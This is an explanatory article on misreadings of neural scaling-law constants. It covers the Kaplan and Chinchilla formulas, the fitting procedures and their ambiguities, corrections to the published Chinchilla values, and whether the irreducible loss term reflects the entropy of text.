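# Misreadings of scaling law constants in public and expert capability forecasts

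## What a scaling law is and what its constants stand for

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates the resources used to train a language model to how well the model will predict text. To find one, researchers train many models of different sizes, measure how well each predicts text, and fit a curve to the results. The two best-known formulas come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), written at OpenAI, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), written at DeepMind. Both groups wanted to plan expensive training runs. Forecasters, executives and regulators have since used the constants in these formulas to argue that AI must soon stall, or that it will keep improving for as long as somebody pays. Both arguments tend to go beyond what the constants support.

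### Loss and compute

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could follow a given stretch of text. Tokens are the pieces that software cuts text into before a model processes it, such as short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the largest models of 2022 already had more than 500 billion of them. During pretraining, an algorithm runs the model on a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters a little at a time so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

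Loss is the score for this guessing. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and it does the same for the other words. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. With invented probabilities of 0.2 for "really", 0.5 for "like" and 0.1 for "chocolate", the negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.54. If the model had given "chocolate" a probability of 0.2, the loss would have been 1.30.

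Loss is measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and one that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of Kaplan and colleagues' models would have a loss of 10.8 nats. OpenAI calls the same quantity log-perplexity in its recent publications. Two losses are comparable only if they come from the same test text, split into tokens in the same way, because a coarser or finer split changes the loss per token even when the model predicts the text equally well.

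Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it by counting. Running the model forward on one token costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. With N parameters and D training tokens, the total is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6ND.

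Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Most people name the group's scaling formula after this model.

### From training runs to a formula

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) divides the creation of a scaling law into four stages. Researchers first choose a recipe, which covers the design of the models, the mixture of training text and the settings for each size. They then train the models and measure each one's loss on some chosen text. Finally, a fitting algorithm searches for the constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. The constants are therefore estimates, and they depend on the recipe, the text used to measure loss and the range of model sizes.

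These curves are power laws, which means that doubling one quantity multiplies the other by the same factor, whatever the first quantity's starting value. A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, and the exponent sets its slope.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found a separate power law for each resource, valid when that resource alone holds the model back:

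L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary, and C is the compute in petaflop-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The large numbers in the brackets depend on how the software splits text into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues attached no fundamental meaning to them.

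These formulas have no floor. As N grows without limit, the loss in the first formula approaches zero, which would require a model that could always predict the next word with certainty. Real text is never that predictable. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their trends would have to level off for this reason, but they saw no sign of it in their data, so they had no basis for estimating a floor.

Later in 2020, many of the same researchers added a constant to the power law in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which studied images, video and mathematics problems as well as text. They called the constant the irreducible loss and the power-law part the reducible loss. The reducible loss is the part that, according to the formula, more scale can remove. They could estimate the constant for most of their image and video data but not for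 language, even with results from GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, and their formula for text still had no constant.

Hoffmann and colleagues supplied it two years later. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The term with N stands for what the model loses by having a limited number of parameters, and the term with D for what it loses by training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), later turned up errors in the published values, though they still serve to show how the formula works.

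Take Chinchilla and Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used about the same compute. The published constants give the following losses, in nats per token:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

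Gopher was large for the amount of text it was trained on, and nearly all of its reducible loss comes from the data term. Making the model four times smaller raises the loss by 0.03 nats, while the extra text lowers it by 0.09. The constant E makes up about 87% of Chinchilla's predicted loss in the table. If the formula is right, more scale can reduce that loss by only about a quarter of a nat.

### What the constants stand for

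The irreducible term E is the loss that the formula approaches as model size and data go to infinity. Hoffmann and colleagues thought it should correspond to the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for an ideal predictor, but this interpretation is not part of the fit.

The exponents α and β set how fast the two reducible terms shrink. Doubling the parameters takes about 21% off the size term, and doubling the data takes about 18% off the data term. The 2020 exponents act on the whole loss, so they are not comparable with α and β. A reader who compares 0.34 with 0.076 and concludes that scaling had become more rewarding has misread both numbers.

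The compute-optimal ratio is the number of training tokens per parameter that gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, and for Chinchilla it was 20. It follows from A, B, α and β once C ≈ 6ND fixes the budget, so it is not a sixth constant in the formula, and E does not affect it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the optimum concerns only training loss at a fixed training budget, and that developers who care about the cost of running a model often train a smaller one on far more text.

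The models in both papers are tiny or obsolete by the standards of late 2026, but the additive form is still in use. Mlodozeniec and Frei call it arguably the most popular choice for fitting scaling laws, and *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), which is about getting the same curves from fewer training runs, uses it as a test case. Theorists still use its vocabulary too. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) defines reducible loss as L minus E. It also equates E with the entropy of the data, which no fit can establish.

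### Why forecasters took up the formulas

Before a model exists to be tested, people can make a fair guess at the chips, money and text that will go into it. A scaling law turns that guess into a numerical prediction. The regularity of the curves also helped forecasters, since some trends in Kaplan and colleagues' data held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

Hoffmann and colleagues predicted from their analysis that a smaller model trained on more data would beat Gopher. They then trained one, Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on nearly every test they tried. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right against Gopher's 60.0%. A panel of 73 competitive forecasters had expected the best model of June 2023 to reach 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that mark in March 2022. This was good evidence for the advice about how to split a compute budget between model size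 and data, but weaker evidence for the formula as a long-range forecast, because Gopher and Chinchilla were the only two comparable runs at that scale, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes splitting a budget as the intended use of the Chinchilla formula. In its experiments, the formula described the original runs well when fitted to all of them. But when it was fitted to smaller runs and used to predict larger ones, its errors grew with the gap in compute between the two.

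In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) observed that the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China were all preparing or revising rules for advanced AI, largely on the assumption that more scale in pretraining was the path to more advanced capabilities. The assumption is convenient for regulators because they can count compute before anyone knows what a model can do.

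On 22 November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), published the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, calculated that this loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's own loss curve. These charts plot loss against date, so they reflect everything the companies changed over the years. A scaling law plots loss against resources, and Raschka remarked that he would still like to see OpenAI's plot redrawn with training compute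 in place of the date.

### Limits and guarantees

Two misreadings recur in the forecasts: mistaking a fitted constant for a barrier that AI cannot pass (the limit reading), and mistaking the fitted curve for a guarantee that more resources will bring more capability (the guarantee reading).

In the Hoffmann formula, E is the loss that no amount of scale can get below. Its value of 1.69 nats is an estimate from some 400 runs on one collection of text. People who take scaling laws to mean that language models are nearly finished usually point to E. They treat 1.69 as a property of language and assume that a model close to the lowest possible loss must be close to the limit of what it can do. Henighan and colleagues had already found evidence against the second assumption in 2020. When they retrained image-generating models to classify pictures, classification kept improving with model size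 even after the loss on generating images had almost stopped falling.

The 2020 paper itself contains an early and careful version of the limit reading. Under the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, efficient training needed only slowly growing amounts of data as compute rose. Extended far enough, their compute law therefore predicted a lower loss than their data law allowed for that amount of text. The two curves crossed at around 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 1.7 nats per token. At least one of the laws had to fail by then, and they conjectured that the crossing marked the point where language models of this type reach their maximal performance. They also warned that the figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. The conjecture was soon out of date. Two years later, Chinchilla used about two-thirds of that compute, and Hoffmann and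 colleagues found that data should grow in step with model size, which weakened the case for the slow data growth on which the crossing depended. Their E is close to 1.7, but this means little because the two groups used different text and different tokens.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, plainly stated the guarantee reading in a post of 10 February 2025, reproduced on the web page *llm progress*, when he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Altman puts intelligence where the scaling laws have loss. To forecast intelligence from loss, a forecaster must assume that the curve continues beyond the sizes anyone has tried and that lower loss brings the abilities in question. Kaplan and colleagues left the second assumption to further research, and suggested that smooth progress in loss might conceal abrupt changes in what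 models can do. Henighan and colleagues went further and inferred from their image results that performance on practical tasks also improves with scale.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength at the end of pretraining. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve scientific problems. A forecaster who infers capability directly from the loss curve can therefore overestimate or underestimate it.

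Opinion has swung quickly between the two readings. In his January 2025 draft, Caputo described governments' reliance on scale but also reported growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching a limit. By November 2026, the loss of OpenAI's base models was falling about seven times faster than when he wrote.

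## How the constants are fitted and how firmly the data fix them

A published scaling law normally gives one set of values for E, A, B, α and β, the set that a fitting program found to match the measured losses most closely. Other sets often fit the same runs about as well, but their predictions diverge when a forecaster extends the curve far beyond the largest run.

### The standard fit

The usual procedure is the third of three methods in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. It starts from a table that lists the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the final loss for each training run. For any candidate set of five constants, the formula gives a predicted loss for each run. The residual is the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the measured loss. A residual of 0.01 means the prediction is about 1% too high, whether the measured loss is 2 nats or 4.

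The program then turns each residual z into a penalty h(z), known as the Huber loss:

h(z) = z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ

h(z) = δ(|z| − δ/2) if |z| > δ

The threshold δ is 0.001, so the penalty grows with the square of the miss up to about 0.1% and in proportion to the miss after that. A run that the formula misses by 2% therefore counts about twice as much as one that it misses by 1%. With an ordinary squared penalty, it would count four times as much, and a few outlying runs could pull the curve towards them. Below, "fitting error" means the sum or average of the Huber loss over all runs, to distinguish it from a language model's loss, which measures how well the model predicts text.

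The last step is to find the five constants that give the lowest fitting error. The program picks starting values and passes them to a local optimiser, usually L-BFGS, which adjusts them in small steps until the error stops falling noticeably. The error has several local minima, so a single start can end at one that isn't the lowest. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used a grid of 4,500 starting points, with five values for the logarithm of E, six each for the logarithms of A and B, and five each for α and β. The program keeps the result with the lowest error.

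Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that the boundaries and spacing of this grid are set by rules of thumb. The procedure returns one set of constants and its fitting error, but not how much lower the error could have gone or which other constants fit nearly as well.

### Errors in the published Chinchilla constants

The most influential fit of this kind was flawed. Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI checked it in *Chinchilla Scaling* by rebuilding the data from a chart in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper that shows each run as a coloured dot. They read each run's model size and compute from the dot's position in the graphics file, and its loss from the dot's colour. The colour scale has only 256 shades, which limits the accuracy of the recovered losses to about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and repeated the standard fit on 240 of them. The five they excluded had unusually high losses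 and were all trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter.

| Constant | As published | Before rounding | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The unrounded values come from comments that Hoffmann and colleagues left in the source file of their paper. Because β is an exponent on a very large number, rounding it from 0.2849 to 0.28 makes the data term about 13% too large for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. This error accounts for most of the visible mismatch between the published formula and the runs.

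The rest came from the optimiser. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber penalties over the runs when they should have summed them. This made each improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the optimiser stopped before it reached the minimum. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this after the first version of the replication appeared.

The same fault made the error bars far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the best model size grows with compute to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. To get such a range, researchers refit the formula to many random resamples of the runs and measure how much the estimate varies. Here each refit also stopped early, so the estimates stayed close to their starting point. The Epoch AI team put the standard error at 0.018, which gives an interval about 50 times wider. Hoffmann and colleagues would have needed more than 600,000 training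 runs to get an interval as narrow as the one they published, and they probably had fewer than 500.

The corrected constants matter for anyone who reads E as a limit, because the refit raised E by 0.12 nats, about four times its standard error. At Chinchilla's size and data, the published constants leave about 0.25 nats of reducible loss, and the refitted ones leave 0.16. The refit used no new training runs, but it removed about a third of the improvement that the formula had seemed to allow at that scale. It also made the formula consistent with the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

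### Why E and the exponents trade off

In the refit, E and β went up together. This is typical of such fits, and a simplified formula with only one resource shows why:

L(C) = E + A/C^α

In this invented example, a group has trained models over a hundredfold range of compute, measured in units of the smallest run. Curve A in the table has E = 1.7, a coefficient of 1.5 and an exponent of 0.20. Curve B has E = 1.5, a coefficient of 1.69 and an exponent of 0.165.

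| Compute | Loss on curve A | Loss on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.200 | 3.190 |
| 10 | 2.646 | 2.656 |
| 100 (largest run) | 2.297 | 2.290 |
| 30,000 | 1.891 | 1.808 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.795 | 1.673 |
| No limit | 1.700 | 1.500 |

Within the range of the runs, the curves never differ by more than 0.4%. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, they are 0.08 nats apart. Curve B reaches a loss of 1.89 with about a quarter of the compute that curve A needs. Curve B falls below 1.7 at about 4,100 times the compute of the largest run, while curve A never falls below 1.7, however much compute is used.

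Over a limited range of compute, a loss curve with a high floor and a fast approach to it flattens in the same way as one with a low floor and a slow approach. To tell them apart, a researcher would need runs close to the floor, or losses measured precisely enough to detect a difference of 0.01 nats, and real runs are noisier than that. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how far the measured losses in several published experiments scatter around the fitted curves, and chose standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.05 to imitate that scatter in their simulations.

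Like curves A and B, the two versions of the Chinchilla formula nearly agree at 10 billion training tokens but diverge at 10 trillion. Their size terms are almost equal for a model with a billion parameters. At 10 billion tokens, E plus the data term is 2.275 with the unrounded original constants and 2.276 with the refitted ones. At 10 trillion tokens, the sums are 1.77 and 1.85. The original fit stopped early and produced poor constants, but they were hard to distinguish from good ones over much of the range of the data.

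The fitted constants also depend on the penalty used for prediction errors. Czech and colleagues fitted the formula to 217 of the Chinchilla runs with three different penalties. A squared penalty on the losses gave E = 1.91 and β = 0.46, a squared penalty on their logarithms gave E = 1.89 and β = 0.44, and a Huber penalty gave E = 1.83 and β = 0.41. None of these choices is a mistake, but the highest and lowest values of E differ by 0.08, more than twice the standard error in the Epoch AI refit. The standard error can be smaller than this spread because it takes the formula and the penalty as given and covers only the variation that comes from which runs a group happened to have.

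The choice of runs can make matters worse. Many groups train all their models at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Suppose that this ratio is 20 and that α and β are equal. Then D is always 20N, and the two reducible terms merge into one:

A/N^α + B/(20N)^α = (A + B/20^α)/N^α

The runs now determine only the sum in the brackets, so a program can raise A, lower B to compensate, and get exactly the same fit. In practice α and β are close but not equal, so there is a single best fit, but small errors in the measured losses cause large changes in the constants. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) identifies this combination of a fixed ratio and similar exponents as an inherent weakness of many published fits. A law fitted this way may still predict more runs at the same ratio, but it is unreliable at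 other ratios.

Even a varied set of runs leaves some constants poorly determined. In a noise-free simulation, Czech and colleagues found that A and B could change near the best fit with almost no effect on the fitting error. They also made the search easier by using the fact that the formula is linear in E, A and B once α and β are fixed. A standard calculation then gives the best values of those three exactly, so the program only has to search over α and β. This finds the best fit far more reliably, but the fitting error still changes very little near it, so different constants fit almost equally well.

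### How far near-equal fits diverge

Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much this matters for forecasts. They used four published sets of runs: 123 from the Chinchilla paper, 133 from Meta's work on its Llama 3 models, 149 from Apple, and 81 from Delphi, an open set of models built for studying scaling. For each set they ran the standard fit from 3,125 starting points, close to Hoffmann and colleagues' number, and recorded the fitting error. They then searched for other sets of constants that fitted the same runs at least as well, and picked the two that gave the highest and lowest predictions for a model with 300 times the compute of the largest run and 20 tokens per parameter.

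The two extremes' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best of the four sets and 146 in the worst. Based on the fitting error alone, a group would have had no reason to publish one extreme as its scaling law rather than the other.

Gaps look larger in compute than in loss because, with the refitted Chinchilla constants and at about Chinchilla's scale, a 1% change in loss corresponds to roughly a factor of two in compute. Small errors in loss matter little to a forecaster who only wants to predict the next model's loss. But predicting when AI developers will reach a certain loss requires estimating the compute needed, and a 14-fold uncertainty in compute can shift the predicted date by years.

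The disagreement has two causes, and Mlodozeniec and Frei tried to separate them. One is poor optimisation, since a fit that stops short of the best constants is easy to match. To measure how far short the fit had stopped, they wrote a program that divides the space of possible constants into boxes and calculates the lowest fitting error that any constants in each box could achieve. If that error is higher than the error of the best fit found so far, the program discards the box. Otherwise, it cuts the box in two and repeats the process. The search gives a guaranteed limit on how far the best fit it found is from the true minimum.

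By this measure, the standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei had averaged the penalties and left the optimiser's settings at their defaults, as is common, so part of the excess error may have the same cause as the early stop in the Chinchilla paper. More starting points usually helped, but on the Llama 3 runs a grid of 32 starts found a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

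The other cause is ambiguity in the data, which would remain even with perfect optimisation. Mlodozeniec and Frei call it the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for many different models fitting the same data about equally well. They demonstrated it with ten artificial data points covering four orders of magnitude in compute, with 2% noise. Two fits of a formula with three constants both came within 1% of the lowest possible fitting error. At 300 times the range of the data, their estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. The predicted loss at that point could be anything from 0.12 to 0.24.

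This example is a warning about what can happen, not an estimate of what usually does. Mlodozeniec and Frei made the data ambiguous on purpose by drawing them from a line that bends partway, with an exponent of 0.47 before the bend and 0.33 after it. For the four real sets, their program was too slow to map the possible predictions of a five-constant formula at such a tight tolerance. The range from 14 to 146 therefore mixes both causes, and it is still unknown how much of the range better optimisation would remove. The range may also be too narrow, because they found the extreme fits with a local search that could have missed more extreme ones. Each data point also comes from a single training run, and a repeat with a different random seed would have given a slightly different loss.

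Mlodozeniec and Frei plotted the near-optimal region for the constants in another artificial example but did not tabulate ranges. The region is long, thin and curved. Along its length, E, the coefficient and the exponent change together while the fit stays good. Separate error bars for each constant do not show which combinations are possible. Someone who takes E from one paper and an exponent from another can end up with a curve that fits neither set of runs.

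### Parabolas and other formulas

Some groups avoid the five-constant search by using the second of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods. They choose several compute budgets and train models of different sizes at each one. Small models with a lot of data do badly, as do large models with little data, so a plot of loss against the logarithm of model size is U-shaped. They fit a parabola to each curve, take its lowest point as the best model size for that budget, and draw a straight line through these points on logarithmic axes. DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have all used the method. It shows how model size and data should grow with compute, but it doesn't give an estimate of E.

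Czech and colleagues showed that the method is biased even when the data are perfect. The U is only approximately a parabola. Unless α and β are equal, one side is steeper than the other, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola lies slightly to one side of the true minimum. They applied the method to noise-free losses generated from the published Chinchilla formula and extrapolated to a budget of 10²⁴ operations. The method underestimated the best number of tokens by about 5% when the model sizes at each budget ranged from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size. When the sizes ranged from half to twice the best, the error was 0.3%.

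Errors are larger when the tested model sizes are not centred on the best one, which is hard to avoid because researchers don't yet know the best size. If the centre drifts relative to the best size as budgets grow, the exponents are wrong too, and the error grows the further the fit is extrapolated. Czech and colleagues estimated that, for Meta's Llama 3 runs, the parabola method recommended about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the formula. At the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, following that recommendation would waste about 6.5% of the compute, or $1.4 million (90% interval $412,000 to $2.9 million).

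Loss changes little near the best allocation of compute, so the best allocation is hard to locate, but missing it does little harm. A developer who misjudges the best amount of training data by 60% wastes only 6.5% of the compute. Developers can therefore work with imprecise constants. The imprecision matters more for forecasters who quote the constants as facts about AI.

So far, every fit has assumed that the formula itself is right. Hoffmann and colleagues' version adds a size term and a data term, so the benefit of extra data is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this assumption at Meta by estimating directly from measured losses how the benefit of one resource changes with the other. They found that growing both together lowers the loss by more than the additive formula allows. They proposed adding a sixth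 constant, k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, this is the Hoffmann formula. Videau and colleagues fitted both versions to 134 training runs of their own and to 404 runs published by another group, holding back the largest runs from each set to test the fits. They also repeated the fits using only runs that took little compute, which were small models trained on varying amounts of data and models of varying sizes trained briefly.

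| Runs used for the fit | E with k fixed at 1 | E with k free | Fitted k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's runs, full set | 1.75 | 1.14 | 0.31 |
| Meta's runs, cheap edges | 2.16 | 1.18 | 0.31 |
| Other group's runs, full set | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Other group's runs, cheap edges | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The two groups' losses are on different scales, so they can be compared only within a group. Adding one constant lowered E by 0.61 in Meta's runs and to nearly zero in the other group's runs.

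The reason is the same trade-off as between curves A and B. A value of k below 1 makes the reducible loss shrink more slowly. For Meta's full set, once data are plentiful, the reducible loss falls with model size to the power 0.34 in the Hoffmann formula and to the power αk, about 0.23, in the new one. A slower decline needs a lower floor to match the same measurements. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the loss can fall to zero. None of their runs came near the scale at which loss would stop falling, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is permanent. This counts against reading E as the entropy of text, because that entropy cannot depend on whether the formula includes a sixth constant.

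E also depended on which runs went into the fit. With the Hoffmann formula, it was 1.75 on Meta's full set and 2.16 on the low-compute edges. It varied by only about 0.02 when Videau and colleagues refitted the formula to different subsamples of each set. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026) report the same dependence in *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*.

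On Meta's data, the extra constant in the new formula made predictions much more accurate. For three test runs with about ten times the compute of the largest run in the fit, the new formula's average error was 0.70%, against 5.17% for the Hoffmann formula. For the most distant test runs in the other group's data, the errors were much closer, at 2.31% and 2.46%. On the original Chinchilla runs, the two formulas were about equally accurate. The Hoffmann formula's additive form therefore seems adequate for some collections of runs and clearly wrong for others, and a good fit within the data is not enough to tell which case applies. On Meta's full set, the Hoffmann formula explained more than 99% of the variation in loss among runs similar in size to those in the fit, but its predictions for the much larger runs were still off by 5%.

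### Extrapolations that worked

Scaling laws have still predicted the loss of large runs remarkably well. The clearest case is Delphi, a series of models that the Marin project, which trains language models in the open, built with a single recipe. Mlodozeniec and Frei used its smaller runs. Marin's researchers fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and registered a forecast for the largest before they trained it. That model had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, using 10²³ operations. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the documentation for one of the smaller models, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss. The forecast needed 300 times less compute than the run itself.

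Registering the forecast in advance is important because so many fits are acceptable that a researcher who already knows the answer can easily find one that would have predicted it. Marin has since repeated the exercise with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gave the forecast as 2.252, and the final loss was lower.

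Simple methods can also predict well over shorter extrapolations. In one test, Videau and colleagues sorted the other group's runs by their ratio of tokens to parameters and held back the eight runs at each ratio that used the most compute. A plain power law with a floor, fitted separately to the remaining runs at each ratio, predicted the held-out losses with an average error of 0.99%. The full Hoffmann formula, fitted once to all the remaining runs, had an average error of 2.34%. The power law's task is easier because it doesn't have to predict the effect of changing the ratio. A developer who scales up a fixed recipe doesn't need that prediction either.

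Marin's forecast for Delphi came within 0.2% at about 10²³ operations, roughly 300 times the compute of the largest of the 81 Delphi runs in Mlodozeniec and Frei's study (3.64 × 10²⁰ operations). At that scale, Mlodozeniec and Frei found constants that matched the small runs no worse than the standard fit but implied compute requirements at least 14 times apart. Both findings can be true. Marin's law was one of the accurate ones, and the consistent recipe probably helped by keeping the small runs close to a single smooth curve. However, the small runs could not have shown in advance that this law was better than its rivals, and two published successes are too few to show how often a group picks an accurate law.

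A large run also rules out many of the competing curves. Curves A and B are about 4% apart at 300 times the largest run, so a run at that scale, measured to within 0.2%, would show which is wrong. The curves that still fit would agree up to the new largest run and diverge beyond it. E would be better known but still an extrapolation, because no training run has infinite scale.

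## The irreducible term and the entropy of text

Better data would narrow the range of values for E but wouldn't settle what E represents. Readers often take it to be the entropy of text, the part of the loss that no model could remove. The mathematics behind this idea is sound, and it also shows what would have to be true before anyone could read the entropy off a fitted curve.

### Why loss has a floor

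Suppose that after some context each possible next token y has a true probability p(y), and that a model gives it the probability q(y). The model's expected loss on that token is a sum over the whole vocabulary:

L = −Σ p(y) ln q(y)

Adding and subtracting ln p(y) inside the sum splits the loss into two parts:

L = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln (p(y) / q(y))

The first part is the entropy of the next token. It does not depend on the model's probabilities, so training cannot change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. Averaging over contexts gives the same split for a whole body of text.

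If three words could come next, with true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03 nats. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has an expected loss of 1.30 nats, of which 0.27 is KL divergence. A perfect model would still have an expected loss of 1.03 nats, because even the true probabilities don't determine which word the writer will pick.

The Hoffmann formula has the same form, with E in place of the entropy and the two shrinking terms in place of the KL divergence. But the split above is exact for any model, while the formula is a curve fitted to a few hundred runs. E equals the entropy only under further conditions.

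Reading E as the entropy of text assumes that the model approaches the true probabilities as parameters and data grow without limit. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) makes this assumption in a footnote. If a training method missed some pattern in the text at every size, the resulting KL divergence would never shrink, and a fit would count it as part of E. This reading also assumes that the formula keeps the right shape far beyond the largest run, which Videau and colleagues' sixth constant puts in doubt.

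For E to be read as the entropy of text, the training text and the test text have to come from the same source. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages and also tested them on books and Wikipedia. Loss on the books and Wikipedia fell along with loss on the web pages, with a roughly constant offset. Some of that offset may be a real difference in entropy between the sources, and some may be extra loss from the mismatch between training and test text. A curve fitted to the losses on books and Wikipedia would include both in E.

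The tokeniser has to stay fixed too, and so does the context length, because a longer context lowers the entropy by giving the predictor more preceding text. OpenAI's figures below 0.8 nats per token are for its own code, so they do not show that anyone has gone below a floor of 1.69.

Even the true probabilities are an idealisation. Web text mixes recipes, court rulings and football reports, and the mixture depends on who collected it. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) expresses doubt that anyone could specify the correct probability distribution for text in a natural language. "The entropy of text" has no single value, although a particular data source can have an entropy.

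### What a corpus can reveal

After a few hundred words, almost every context in a test corpus is unique, so the corpus shows the token that came next but not the others that might have. If a model gave that token a probability of 0.5, its loss there is 0.69 nats. This loss could be all entropy, if the writer could just as easily have chosen another word, or all KL divergence, if anyone who understood the passage would have been certain of the next word.

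Arora and Goyal illustrate the second case with a well-known test sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Human readers know that "they" refers to the councilmen. Language models from around 2016 gave the councilmen and the demonstrators about equal probability, so their loss on a question about who feared violence was 0.69 nats, all of it avoidable. Arora and Goyal conclude that separating entropy from excess loss requires human judgement as well as the corpus.

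Human judgement is poorly suited to this, however, because people are bad at predicting tokens. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people read passages from the web and guess the next token, seeing the right answer before they moved on to the next one. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same collection of text, and GPT-Neo-125M, with only 125 million parameters, did better than every player. Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. Some of the gap may come from the unfamiliar way software splits words, since the gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens.

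Loss, unlike the share of correct first guesses, can't be measured directly in people, because nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for each token. A second game therefore measured it indirectly. In this game, 54 people saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, the real one and one produced by a small language model, and judged how likely each was. From the ratios of these probabilities, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated that the players' loss was higher than that of GPT-2-large, a small model by 2022 standards. The estimate covers only 120 passages. The method also tends to make any predictor look better than it is, which strengthens the conclusion that people are worse than GPT-2-large at this task.

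They also traced an earlier figure, more flattering to humans, that put human perplexity (the exponential of loss) at about 12 per word, against 20.5 for GPT-3. It came from a study in which people rated how human sentences sounded. The researchers then estimated what a human would score by extending a curve fitted to weak models far beyond its data.

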